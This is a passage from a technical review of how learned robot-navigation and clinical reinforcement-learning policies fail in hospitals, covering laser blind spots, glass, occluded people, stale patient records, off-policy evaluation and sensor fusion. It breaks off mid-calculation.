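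The last group of failures occurs even when the laser readings are correct, because a scanner that measures in one horizontal plane cannot detect anything above or below it. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, write that most mobile robots carry such a scanner 10 to 20 cm above the floor. At that height it detects only the shins of a walking person. The shoes lie below the beam and extend 20 to 30 cm forward from the ankle, so a robot that keeps 25 cm away from a shin may still run over a foot. A bed appears as a few castors with open floor between them, and an overbed tray table may appear only as its column. A tall robot that steers into the apparently open space hits the bed frame or the tray.

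Vaglio and colleagues built this blind spot into their simulator. The simulated laser detects only the legs, but hitting a shoe still counts as a collision, so a policy trained in the simulator by reinforcement learning can learn to leave room for feet it never senses. They then ran the policy on a real TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot. The same approach should work for beds if the simulated laser detects only the castors and the collision check covers the whole frame.

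Some policies use leg detection for more than avoiding people. *Patient–Robot Co-Navigation of Crowded Hospital Environments* (2023) describes a robotic walking assistant, trained by reinforcement learning and tested only in simulation, that matches its speed to the patient behind it. A separate network finds legs in the rear laser scan, and the software treats the nearest pair as the patient's. If a nurse stepped between the patient and the robot, the policy would presumably receive the nurse's walking speed instead.

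### Zero or maximum range

When no reflection comes back, the designer must choose what number the policy receives. Zero and the scanner's maximum range are both common choices, and they have opposite effects.

If a black trolley 60 cm wide and 2 m ahead reflects too little light for the laser to detect, about 17 neighbouring beams return nothing at one-degree spacing. If the software codes these beams as maximum range, the trolley looks like a deep opening to the policy, and a policy trained to make progress may drive into it. Coding them as zero makes an obstacle appear to touch the robot, so the policy will probably stop or swerve. That is safer in this case, but in a large entrance hall many beams correctly return nothing, and zeros would surround the robot with obstacles that don't exist.

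The effect of a range error also depends on how the list of distances is shortened. If the policy receives only the shortest distance in each group of beams, one zero overrides all the correct readings in its group, whereas a maximum-range value has no effect as long as another beam in the group returns a shorter distance.

Vaglio and colleagues trained with both codes. In each simulated scan they set a random 3% of the beams to zero and another 3% to maximum range, on top of ordinary noise. This should teach a policy to disregard a stray value between good neighbours, but it is poor preparation for the black trolley. If each beam independently has a 3% chance of reading maximum range, 17 adjacent beams will practically never all do so at once, so the policy will have seen such a gap in training only where the way really was clear.

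A third option is to give the policy a separate flag that marks each reading as valid or missing. Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* for a walking robot with a three-dimensional laser scanner. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the encoder on simulated scans with up to 80% of readings removed and required it to reconstruct which readings were valid. They also varied the part of the view that the robot's own head blocks.

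Some missing sectors are permanent and known in advance. In *RangeNav* (2026), a luggage box blocked the robot's laser to the rear, so the team blanked out that 120-degree sector of each scan before it reached the policy. The policy was trained entirely in simulation, and the real robot then drove among pedestrians, through construction sites and in the dark.

A flag does nothing for glass, because a beam that goes through a pane and hits the wall behind gives a valid reading.

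### Policies with noisy ranges

The early evidence comes from simulation. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (Francis, Faust and colleagues, 2019) combined a map of waypoints with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to drive short stretches. The policy received 64 laser distances across 220 degrees and no camera images. The software joined two waypoints only if the policy had driven between them in at least 18 of 20 simulated attempts, so the route avoided stretches the policy handled badly.

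The team trained the policy with a typical range error of 0.1 m and then tested it with larger ones. At 0.9 m, three times the radius of the robot, its success rate fell by 28%. The success rates of two systems that followed waypoints with hand-written obstacle avoidance fell to about 1%. However, the errors were independent and changed with each decision, five times per second, so false swerves to the left and right soon offset each other. An error that persists, such as a trolley missing from the robot's inputs, would not cancel out in this way.

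Francis and colleagues also drove real robots for more than 5.8 km through offices and a mock living room, with 85.8% success. They added no noise in those runs, so they showed tolerance of large errors only in simulation.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested laser and camera policies separately in a simulated maze 10 m square. The camera went black, but the laser kept returning 20 distances, each with a random error of up to 5 m whenever the robot was inside a marked zone. The robot always had the exact distance and direction to its goal.

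Policies trained without noise using two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, reached the goal in 87.2% (TD3) and 83.0% (PPO) of runs in a clean maze. With a noisy zone of 7 m by 7 m, success fell to 51.4% for TD3 and 35.2% for PPO.

Training with some noise seemed to help PPO, but the routes of 100 individual runs show at what price:

| PPO policy trained | Tested | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
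|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | Clean maze | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Without noise | 7 m noisy zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| With 3 m noisy zones | Clean maze | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| With 3 m noisy zones | 7 m noisy zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without noise often stopped when its readings became strange. The one trained with noise kept driving, so it succeeded nearly twice as often but also crashed more than twice as often. Stopping is better on a ward, since staff can rescue a stationary robot. Training with noise did not help TD3.

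The reward explains much of this. The robot lost 1 point for a crash, gained 1 for reaching the goal, and lost 1/50 for every step, with a limit of 50 steps. A robot that stood still until time ran out therefore lost 1 point, the same as the penalty for a crash. Leaving discounting aside, if a run lasts 25 steps on average, driving blindly scores better than standing still when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. With a crash penalty of 10 points, it would have to succeed more than about 86% of the time. A success rate doesn't distinguish crashes from stops, so anyone comparing policies for ward use needs a separate figure for each.

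### Unfamiliar obstacles and glass on real robots

Compton and colleagues ran their policy on a real humanoid robot, with ten pairs of start and goal positions for each set of obstacles. The robot touched nothing among solid, simple shapes like those in training. It collided in two of ten runs among ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out, and in four of ten among thin tubes hanging at head height, which the team chose because they have so little surface for the laser to detect. The robot reached its goal in all 30 runs, and the team counted every run as a success, including those with collisions.

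The team repeated the runs with a safety filter, a separate program that alters the policy's speed command just enough to keep the robot clear of whatever the laser has detected. With the unfamiliar obstacles, the robot collided in none of 20 runs with the filter, compared with six collisions in 20 runs without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that the laser had detected enough of the hanging tubes for the robot to avoid them, and that the policy failed to use that information. The filter slowed the robot, raising the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 11.0 seconds among the ladders and from 5.5 to 6.9 seconds among the tubes.

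This filter fails with glass because it uses the same laser points. In one trial, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and a window with cardboard because the robot might otherwise have tried to walk through them. They conclude that a laser alone is not enough near transparent obstacles.

Standard mapping software makes the same mistake. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), such software left a hole in a drone's map where a glass door stood in a corridor, and planned a path through the door. The team did not let the drone fly that path. Their own system made the drone touch the suspected pane to confirm it and then fly over the top. The drone took 24 seconds to cover less than 7 m this way. A ward robot could also bump gently into suspected glass, but doing this at every door would hardly be practical.

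Mapping the glass beforehand is more promising. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision model to mark glass in camera images and uses laser points from the surrounding structure to work out where the pane stands. Over more than 2.1 km of real driving in nine buildings, the version with a panoramic camera mapped 85% of the glass. The paper also measures how much free space the system wrongly marked as glass, because a false pane across a doorway would stop the robot from going through.

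That leaves 15% of the glass unmapped. A planner can use such a map directly, but a policy that steers by raw laser distances benefits only if engineers add the mapped panes to its input, for instance by shortening any distance measured through a pane so that it ends at the glass. Most hospital glazing stays where it is, so staff could also mark it on the map by hand or stick an opaque strip on it at the height of the scanner. A sliding glass door needs more care because its map entry is wrong whenever the door is open.

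### Curtains, doors and corners

A more accurate laser does not help with a person behind a curtain, because the scanner already gives the correct distance to the curtain. The policy makes no allowance for someone coming out from behind it.

How late the robot detects a person in a doorway depends on its own path. Let it drive at a distance a from a wall with an open doorway ahead. Someone stands a distance b behind the line of the wall and a distance c past the nearer door post. The robot first has a clear line to that person when it is

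x = a · c / b

short of the post. With b = 0.5 m and c = 0.45 m, a robot that keeps 0.4 m from the wall detects the person only 36 cm before the post. If it keeps 1.2 m away, it does so 1.08 m before. At 1 m/s, that is the difference between a third of a second and just over one second in which to brake.

Ordinary rewards lead the policy to stay close to the wall, because they reward every centimetre of progress and the shortest way round a corner runs beside the wall. Tan and colleagues added a reward term based on how much the laser scan changes. They add up the distances in each scan and compare the total with the previous scan's. The policy gets a small bonus if the totals differ by less than about half a per cent, and a penalty if they differ by more. When the robot rounds a corner fast and close to the wall, a new corridor comes into view within a few scans and the total jumps. The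 policy therefore learned to slow down and take corners wide. They raised the term's weight in stages during training, each time the success rate passed 90%.

In simulation, another robot crossed the corner at 1.7 m/s. The new policy slowed and avoided it, while a policy with the usual distance reward kept its speed and collided. The same happened with real robots at a corridor corner. These are single demonstrations, and the paper gives no collision rate for corners. Its success rates of 94% at 0.5 m/s and 91% at 1 m/s come from simulated obstacle courses that test navigation in crowded spaces in general.

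This reward probably does little to make a robot slow down beside closed curtains. A robot driving along a row of them gets almost the same scan each time, as it would beside a wall.

### Inferring people from memory and from others

A policy can sometimes infer that someone is out of sight nearby. It can use its memory of a person who has just walked behind a trolley, or the movements of visible people. For example, if three people in a corridor suddenly turn aside, there may be something in front of them that the robot cannot detect.

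Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning to use both clues. Its input was a map of the surroundings, 10 m square, in which each cell was free (0), occupied (1) or unknown (0.5), and it covered the last second in four steps. The simulator also had a complete map with every hidden person on it. The team first trained one encoder to compress the complete map into a short list of numbers, z_G. A second encoder received only the partial maps and produced its own list, z_O. Training then penalized the difference

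‖z_G − z_O‖²

so the second encoder had to fill in, from the movements it could observe, what the first could read off directly. In use, the robot needs only the second encoder.

The test was a simulated crowd of six people who avoided each other but ignored the robot, with 500 runs for each policy:

| What the policy received | Extra encoder training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partial map | No | 79% | 21% |
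| Partial maps from the last second | No | 82% | 18% |
| Partial maps from the last second | Yes | 91% | 9% |
| Complete maps from the last second | No | 87% | 13% |
| Complete maps from the last second | Yes | 97% | At most 3% |

The extra training halved collisions, from 18% to 9%. Memory alone helped only slightly, though the first policy already had some memory because its network was recurrent.

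It is less certain that the policy avoided collisions because it located hidden people. The same extra training raised success by ten points with complete maps, where nobody was hidden. The training seems to have produced a better summary of the scene in general, which could account for much of the gain with partial maps too. Mun and colleagues also measured how much the inferred maps differed from the true ones. In the hidden areas, the inferred maps scored 398, and maps that left those areas unknown scored 400 (lower is better). They attribute the small difference to the encoder concentrating on people who might get in the robot's way and neglecting the rest, and their example images fit that explanation.

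The team also ran a version of the policy on a real TurtleBot with a laser scanner. When three people suddenly turned right, the robot inferred that there was a hidden person on the left and avoided a collision. This was a single demonstration, and the inference depended on the movement of three visible people. When a patient steps out from behind a curtain into an empty corridor at night, there is nobody else whose movement could reveal the patient.

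*KinematicRL* (2026) deals with the related problem that the number of people the robot detects keeps changing as they move in and out of view. Its policy, also trained by reinforcement learning, has a gate that balances immediate reaction against memory.

### Allowing for people who may not be there

A robot can assume that someone is hidden instead of guessing whether anyone is. *Watch out! There may be a Human* (Singamaneni, Favier and Alami, 2022) describes a planner that finds places where an unseen person could suddenly appear, such as doorways, and adapts the robot's path and speed there. The planner is not a learned policy, but a similar check can run alongside one.

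Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, built such a check as a filter for the commands of any controller. It treats every area the sensors cannot cover as possibly occupied, and lets that area grow with time. After s seconds, a hidden person who moves at no more than speed v can have come as far as

v · s + r

from the edge of the area, where r allows for the size of the robot and the person. The filter permits a command only if the robot could still carry out a prepared escape manoeuvre without entering any of the growing areas. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command that passes.

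A hardware test put a small robot behind a wall at a blind crossing. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the other robot drove on and reacted too late to avoid a collision. With the new filter, it steered away from the hidden area before anything appeared, and reached its goal. Each update took less than 5 milliseconds in the simulated tests.

In 100 random scenes from those harder simulations, at the highest density of moving obstacles, a robot with limited turning finished 86% of its runs and one with limited braking finished 70%. The rest ended in a collision or with no permissible command left. The mathematical guarantee holds only if nobody exceeds the assumed speed and the filter checks every instant of the escape. The tests assumed a speed of 1 m/s, which is slower than a nurse in a hurry walks, and the software checks only a sample of instants.

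No filter can remove the risk of contact with someone who steps out from behind a curtain. If a robot passes 1.2 m from a row of curtains, a person coming out at 1 m/s can reach it in about 1.2 seconds, even if it has stopped. A rule against all possible contact would therefore keep the robot out of the corridor. Designers have to decide which contacts to rule out, for example by accepting that a person may walk into a stationary robot but forbidding the robot from driving into a person. They can then set the speed limit from the robot's stopping distance.

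### Sensors on the ceiling

Another remedy is to give the robot a second viewpoint. The University of Waterloo's announcement *System created for autonomous robot helpers in busy hospitals* (April 2026) describes ceiling-mounted sensor units for hospitals and care homes. Each unit has cameras, a laser scanner, a processor and a wireless link to the cloud, which sends the robots their control commands.

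A unit above a corridor junction covers both sides of the corner at once, including people whom the robot's own laser cannot reach. It also covers beds and tray tables that a scanner near the floor would miss. The announcement gives no collision figures and does not specify whether a learned policy or a conventional planner produces the commands. A unit in the corridor cannot see past a drawn curtain, so the hospital would need another unit inside the bay, with a camera over a patient who drew the curtain for privacy.

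The wireless link is a new source of failure. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a robot travelling at 1 m/s has moved 20 cm since the sensors recorded the scene. If the connection drops, the robot loses its view round the corner and its steering commands at the same time, so it still needs its own scanner and enough onboard software to stop.

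## Patient and task records as inputs

A camera or laser scanner measures the ward as it is now, while a record input contains what a person or another machine observed and stored earlier. Records can contain facts that none of the robot's sensors could measure, such as that the patient in bed 9 has an unstable spine and must not be moved. But they are out of date if something has changed since the last entry.

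In principle, hospital records can give a robot its destinations, the urgency of each job, and a list of patients it must not disturb or move. Recent dispatch research uses them for destinations and urgency, and tests the results in simulation. The software that reads the records assigns the jobs, and a separate planner works out the robot's route.

### Assigning jobs to robots

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (Garces, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used a year of real nursing requests from four inpatient floors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Each floor had six simulated robots that measured vital signs and three that delivered medicines. The software took the destination from the patient's room information and added a stop at a supply room for medicine deliveries.

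When a robot is free or nearly free, the scheduler lists up to 20 jobs the robot could take, plus the option of waiting. It simulates the next hour using 20 samples of possible requests and chooses the option with the best estimated outcome. This lookahead makes the method model-based reinforcement learning. Its neural networks only forecast requests.

Forecasts learned from old records go wrong when demand changes, so the scheduler has two protections. It compares recent forecasts with actual requests and can cut a forecast's weight to as little as 5%. It can also withdraw a job that no robot has started if a more urgent one arrives. Withdrawal accounted for most of the improvement in the busiest weeks, when the average wait was 49.3 seconds with neither protection, 49.4 with reweighting alone, 46.8 with withdrawal alone, and 46.0 with both.

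The average gain is only about three seconds. In those weeks, the full scheduler shortened the typical day's average wait by about 5% and longest waits by about 10% compared with simpler dispatch methods. Almost every method completed every request. The tests varied the number of requests but not their accuracy, because the simulator treated every room number as correct.

Real records can also lack facts that a dispatcher needs. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) uses 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. The data include times and routes but no contents, priorities or deadlines, so Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume them. In their main scenario, 84% of the jobs were laboratory specimens, all urgent and due within 25 minutes.

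Their controller is a hand-written rule, not a learned policy. It gives an urgent job to a robot only if no human porter is free, a robot is free, and

T · (1 + 0.15 P) ≤ s

where T is the estimated trip time, P measures how busy the lifts are, and s is the time left before the deadline. Jobs that are not urgent have to pass further tests. The rule depends on s being right. If the software counts the 25 minutes from the moment a nurse enters the order, and the nurse enters it 15 minutes late, the rule works with 25 minutes when only ten remain.

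In the first set of simulations, adding two robots raised the share of late or unfinished jobs by 0.37 percentage points, and by 0.82 points among urgent jobs. Staff spent 56 minutes a day per 100 beds loading, unloading, cleaning and sometimes rescuing the robots. When Siwek and Świetlicka assumed a mix of priorities within each type of job, the robots made almost no difference to overall lateness (7.09% compared with 7.14% for porters alone), but lateness among urgent jobs rose from 0.24% to 1.42%.

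A later set of simulations included the walk to each pickup. With a large staff and two lifts, lengthening the assumed deadline for specimens from 25 to 60 minutes lowered porters' lateness from 55% to 38%. The choice of dispatch controller changed lateness by at most 1.4 percentage points in any two-lift scenario. The specimen deadline, which was missing from the records, therefore affected lateness far more than the controller did.

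### SafeDQN and critically ill patients

A robot that crosses a room during a resuscitation could do serious harm. In 2021, Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, in *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, described SafeDQN, a deep reinforcement-learning policy that delivers supplies while steering around critically ill patients. It does not take their condition from records. It estimates it from video, on the assumption that very sick patients have more staff around them and that those staff move faster:

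score = v · P / (1 + T)

Here v is the average movement in the video, P is the largest number of people visible, and T is the number of patients under treatment in the department. The same resuscitation therefore scores lower on a busy day. With four people visible and v = 0.5, it scores 0.4 if the department has four patients and 0.1 if it has 19.

Taylor and colleagues trained and tested the policy in a simulated grid of corridors, using 689 video clips collected largely by searching for medical television programmes. The policy lost 0.30 points for entering the area of a critically ill patient and 0.15 for entering that of a less ill one, and it gained 1 point for reaching its goal. On the map where the difference was clearest, it entered the areas of critically ill patients 0.3 times per run, compared with 1.0 and 1.5 times for two standard shortest-path planners. On the other three maps,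 all three methods averaged 0.3 such entries per run or fewer.

The test does not show that SafeDQN can recognise who is critically ill, because the researchers labelled the clips by the number of people in them and had no clinical diagnosis. Watching the room gives the robot current information, while a nurse may chart a cardiac arrest only after it is over. But the robot needs the record for patients who must lie still after surgery or are in isolation with an infection, because they may look like anyone else asleep in bed.

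### How records change

An archive lists a blood pressure taken at 10:00 under that time, even if the nurse typed it in at 11:30. A policy trained on the archive therefore learns to act on values that it would not yet have on a ward. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) asks researchers to identify variables that are unavailable when a decision is made. For a robot, the equivalent precaution is to replay each entry in training at the time the hospital's software received it.

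A missing value in a record often carries information. A potassium result, for example, is usually missing because no clinician was worried enough to order the test. Much software fills the gap with an average, which can erase this information. The meaning of a gap also changes with working habits, which *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls clinical presence shift. Suppose a ward measures temperature hourly only for patients who cause concern, then starts doing it for everyone. A policy that had learned to treat frequent readings as a sign of danger would now rate every patient as urgent, even though no patient's condition has changed.

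Changes in the codes, units or tests used in patient records can mislead a policy. A blood glucose of 5.5 in millimoles per litre is normal, and equals 99 in milligrams per decilitre. A policy that expects milligrams per decilitre and receives 5.5 would treat the patient as close to death. Smaller changes are harder to notice. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, which used a model to predict which chronic patients were likely to need hospital care. In March 2023, Clalit's laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood, and the recorded values began to drift. Monitoring of the model's inputs detected the drift in mid-2023. That value had little importance in the model, but the same drift in a more important one could have changed the risk scores.

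Replacing the record system can cause several of these changes on the same day. For example, the new order form may set the priority to "routine" by default, where the old one left it blank. The new system may also number rooms differently, or send updates every five minutes instead of immediately. The robot's software may still receive a complete and correctly formatted task list despite these changes.

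Models trained on one hospital's records routinely lose much of their accuracy at another, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026). Part of the reason is that the patients differ. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls this covariate shift if the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, and concept shift if that relation changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of concept shift, in which a sepsis model fails at a new hospital because staff there measure vital signs differently. A stable average can hide worse results for a particular group of patients, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out.

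If two patients' records are swapped, each is attached to the wrong person, but every average, range and count for the ward stays the same. Monitoring of the kind that Clalit used could not detect the swap, because each value is plausible and belongs to a real patient. Only a check on the individual patient, such as comparing the record with a wristband, can reveal it.

### One stale room assignment

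A robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the bedside can go to the wrong patient when a record is out of date. For example, staff might move patient A from bed 12 to bed 7 at 14:00, but not enter the move until 14:40. At 14:10, the pharmacy loads A's blood thinner into the robot, and the task list still gives bed 12 as the destination. At 14:20, patient B arrives from the emergency department and takes bed 12. The robot brings A's blood thinner to B's bed at 14:25.

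The robot's camera and laser are working perfectly and register a clear path and an occupied bed, as they would on any successful trip. If the task list was always right in the simulator, the policy earned its 100 points there by going to the listed bed, and training gave it no reward for checking the list. Better driving would still take the medicine to the wrong patient. A test that counts arrivals at the listed bed would score this trip as a success.

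If patients change beds at a rate λ and staff enter each move after an average delay L, the share of patients whose listed bed is wrong at any moment is about λL. With one move per patient every three days and a delay of 40 minutes, that share is 0.67 hours divided by 72 hours, or 0.9%. A robot that makes 100 deliveries a day would go to the wrong bed about once a day. The real figure could be higher, because new medicines are often ordered around the time of a transfer.

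Rereading the task list at the door would not have helped, since the correction came 15 minutes after the robot arrived. Rereading would help if staff entered the move while the robot was on its way and the software could redirect it mid-trip. The scheduler of Garces and colleagues takes back only jobs that have not started, so a hospital using it would need a separate rule for changed rooms. The more reliable safeguard is to keep the drawer locked until someone scans the wristband of the patient in the bed.

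### A cancer-treatment policy with wrong blood readings

Most measured evidence on faulty records concerns treatment policies, not robots. A treatment policy reads a patient's record and recommends a drug or dose. Like a robot policy, it works in a closed loop, because the treatment it chooses affects the next reading.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent experiment. Its policy decides every 28 days whether to give the drug abiraterone for advanced prostate cancer, based on PSA, a blood marker that rises and falls with tumour size. Abiraterone suppresses the tumour's sensitive cells but not its resistant ones. Continuous treatment removes the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones free to grow, while pausing the drug lets sensitive cells recover and compete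 with them.

All the patients were virtual. A model with two equations describes how the sensitive cells S and the resistant cells R grow. The one for resistant cells is

dR/dt = r · R · (1 − (αS + R) / κ)

where r is their growth rate, κ is the largest number of cells that the body can support, and α = 6 means that each sensitive cell holds back the resistant ones as much as six resistant cells would. Earlier researchers had fitted this model to the PSA records of 32 real patients. Xie and colleagues varied the starting cell numbers of those 32 at random to create a training population and 1,000 separate test patients.

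They trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, with one point of reward for each month before the tumour grew to 20% above its starting size. They then added a random error to each reading:

y = log(B / B₀) + δ, with δ between −0.2 and 0.2

B is the current tumour size and B₀ is its size before treatment. The errors are roughly 20% of the true value, about as much as PSA normally varies between two tests of the same person. One policy trained on exact readings and another on readings with these errors. The comparison includes AT50, a simple rule from a clinical trial that pauses the drug when PSA falls below half its starting value and resumes it when PSA returns to the starting value.

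| Treatment | Months without progression, exact readings | Months with errors | Patients harmed, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 43.8% |
| Policy trained on exact readings | 50.35 | 32.96 | 14.4% |
| Policy trained on readings with errors | 45.94 | 44.49 | 2.0% |

A patient counts as harmed if the tumour progresses more than three months sooner than it would have under continuous treatment, where progression takes 15.81 months on average. With exact readings, the standard policy harmed 0.2% of patients and AT50 harmed 28.4%. The simulations stopped at month 65, when 61.5% of the standard policy's patients still had no progression, so the average times to progression understate how long the best results would last.

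Part of the damage comes from a safety rule that requires the drug to restart when PSA returns to its starting value. With an error of −0.2, a tumour that has grown to 1.2 times its starting size produces a reading of 1.2 × 0.82, or 0.98, so the rule does not apply and the patient goes another month without treatment.

Training with errors reduced the result by 4.4 months when the readings were exact and increased it by 11.5 months when they were not. Another policy, trained against changes in how the disease behaves, reached 38.65 months with the faulty readings even though it had not been trained on them, so training against one kind of disturbance gave some protection against the other.

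The errors in this experiment were independent from month to month, so they were random noise rather than a lasting input shift. The policy also uses the ratio of PSA to its starting value, so the error from a test kit that always reads 15% high would cancel out. Switching kits halfway through treatment, like the switch at Clalit, would distort the ratio, and the experiment does not cover this case.

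### Estimating a new policy's value from old records

Trying an unproven treatment policy on patients to find out how well it works would be unethical. Researchers therefore estimate its value from records of what clinicians did in the past. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common method gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, set it out as follows. For each patient i, multiply over all decisions

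wᵢ = Π (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that clinicians take it)

and then take the weighted average of the outcomes Gᵢ:

V = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose there are ten past patients with one decision each. Clinicians gave nine of them a low dose, and six of the nine survived. They gave one a high dose, and that patient survived too. If survival counts as 100 and death as 0, the clinicians' average is 70. The new policy would give the high dose 90% of the time. The high-dose patient's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each low-dose patient's is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The weights add up to 10, and the estimated value of the new policy is

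(9 × 100 + 6 × 0.11 × 100) / 10 ≈ 97

The new policy's large apparent advantage over the clinicians depends on the one high-dose patient. If that patient had died, the estimate would be 7. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how many patients the estimate is really based on. Here it is 100/81, or about 1.2 patients out of ten.

The problem grows with the number of decisions because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the clinicians to take each recorded action, a patient with 20 decisions gets a weight of over 3,300.

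Sun and Tang measured how a policy's estimated value varies with its effective sample size, using 18,377 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They kept 15% of the stays, about 2,750, for testing. Across the candidate policies, estimates were close to 100 where the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. One policy had an estimated value of 96.9 but an effective sample size of only 2.2. Another, with an effective sample size of 163, had an estimated value of 94.9 and an uncertainty range of 92.7 to 96.9. That range includes the clinicians' value, which was 94.1 on the same scale.

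Zhao explains that this weakness matters so much in medicine because a learning algorithm searches for actions that seem better than current practice, and it may recommend rare ones where the records offer the least support. A large archive does not solve this, since millions of records can contain almost no examples of a rare action in a rare situation. Similarly, if staff never sent a delivery robot past a resuscitation, its logs contain no evidence of what would happen if they did.

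Clinicians also have reasons they don't write down. In the example above, the doctor may have chosen the high dose because the patient looked strong enough to tolerate it. The calculation would then attribute the patient's survival to the dose when it was due to the patient's strength. More elaborate estimators share this problem, so Zhao treats agreement among them as a useful check but not as proof. A record may also list a drug that a doctor ordered but the patient never received.

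Zhao's evidence ladder has six steps: defining the problem in a clinically sensible way, checking whether the records are sufficient to answer the question, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective trials, and monitoring after deployment. Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third step. Most published studies of reinforcement learning in healthcare develop policies from old records, so a high estimated value is an early result and does not show that patients would do better.

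### Sepsis policies since 2018

Much of this caution comes from one line of research. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", which learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis. It condensed each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and most later studies copied this choice.

Sun and Tang recount objections to summarising patient records in four-hour blocks. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues argued that these blocks could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that using one-hour blocks instead led to a significantly different policy. This sensitivity is worrying because only the way of summarising the records had changed.

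Sun and Tang then compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, using the same patients and methods. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour blocks were the most stable overall, but no block length was best in every test. The policies' recommendations also differed substantially from what clinicians did, and as the weighted example shows, estimates from old records are least reliable for such policies.

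Research has continued on both the methods and the range of treatments. In *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling* (July 2026), Yoon and Shah welcomed a study by Hilders and colleagues that combines reinforcement learning with a network that tracks how a patient's sepsis develops over time. But the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most outputs of such models as hypotheses, and calls for prospective trials before they guide bedside care.

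Zhang, Liang and colleagues (August 2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, addressed one of the weaknesses of earlier work by training a policy for steroid doses on one collection of intensive-care records and validating it on another. They filled in missing values statistically, which can erase the information that a gap carries, and used 24-hour time steps, six times as long as the blocks Jeter and colleagues had criticised.

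## Combining sensors and coping when one fails

The usual argument for giving a robot cameras, laser scanners and records is that they fail in different ways. The robot's software must then combine these inputs to choose an action, which is called sensor fusion. The fusion method largely determines how the robot behaves when one input is missing or wrong.

### What each kind of fusion computes

Take a delivery robot with a camera image x₁ and a laser scan x₂. *Early fusion* feeds both into a single network almost unprocessed:

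a = F(x₁, x₂)

Every layer can then relate pixels to distances, including through coincidences in the training data. If one training corridor had both a green floor and a clear laser scan, the network may come to depend on the green floor.

*Late fusion* computes an action from each input separately and combines the results, for instance as a weighted average:

a = w₁ π₁(x₁) + w₂ π₂(x₂)

When each sensor has its own policy and the robot averages their steering commands, a failed camera corrupts only the camera policy's command. But if the camera policy steers left around a trolley and the laser policy steers right, the average steers the robot straight into the trolley.

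*Masked Imitation Learning* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in between, which many learned policies use. Each input has its own encoder, and the software joins the resulting features end to end before the last layers compute the action. Those layers are trained with meaningful numbers in every position, so a block of zeros can badly disrupt their output. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) gives an example from simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. When one agent's sound input dropped to zero in half of all steps, a version with joined features succeeded in 30.9% of runs. In a version that kept a running estimate of the situation, success fell only from 91.4% to 85.2%.

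*Attention-based fusion* calculates the weights afresh at every step. The network turns each input i into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and computes a query q from what it is currently doing. The weights and the result are

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ) and Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

If the camera's score q · k is 2 and the laser's is 0, the camera gets a weight of 0.88 and the laser 0.12. In principle, the weight can move to the laser when the image goes dark. But the network calculates the weights from inputs that may themselves be faulty, and it learns to shift them only if training included such faults.

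*MAMMOTH* (2026), an off-road driving policy with a related design, has one encoder each for colour, thermal, laser-point and speed data, and a separate router that selects which features go to which part of the network.

### When the trusted sensor is wrong

Conventional robots often combine two measurements of the same distance by inverse-variance weighting. If the camera measures z₁ with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ₁, and the laser measures z₂ with σ₂, the estimate is

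d = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

This is the most accurate weighted average as long as both sensors scatter independently around the true distance.

Suppose a person stands 2.0 m away behind a glass partition. The camera measures 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so its weight is 1/0.09, or about 11. The laser beam passes through the glass beside the person and measures the wall at 4.0 m. The software still credits the laser with its usual 0.05 m, which gives a weight of 1/0.0025, or 400. The fused estimate is

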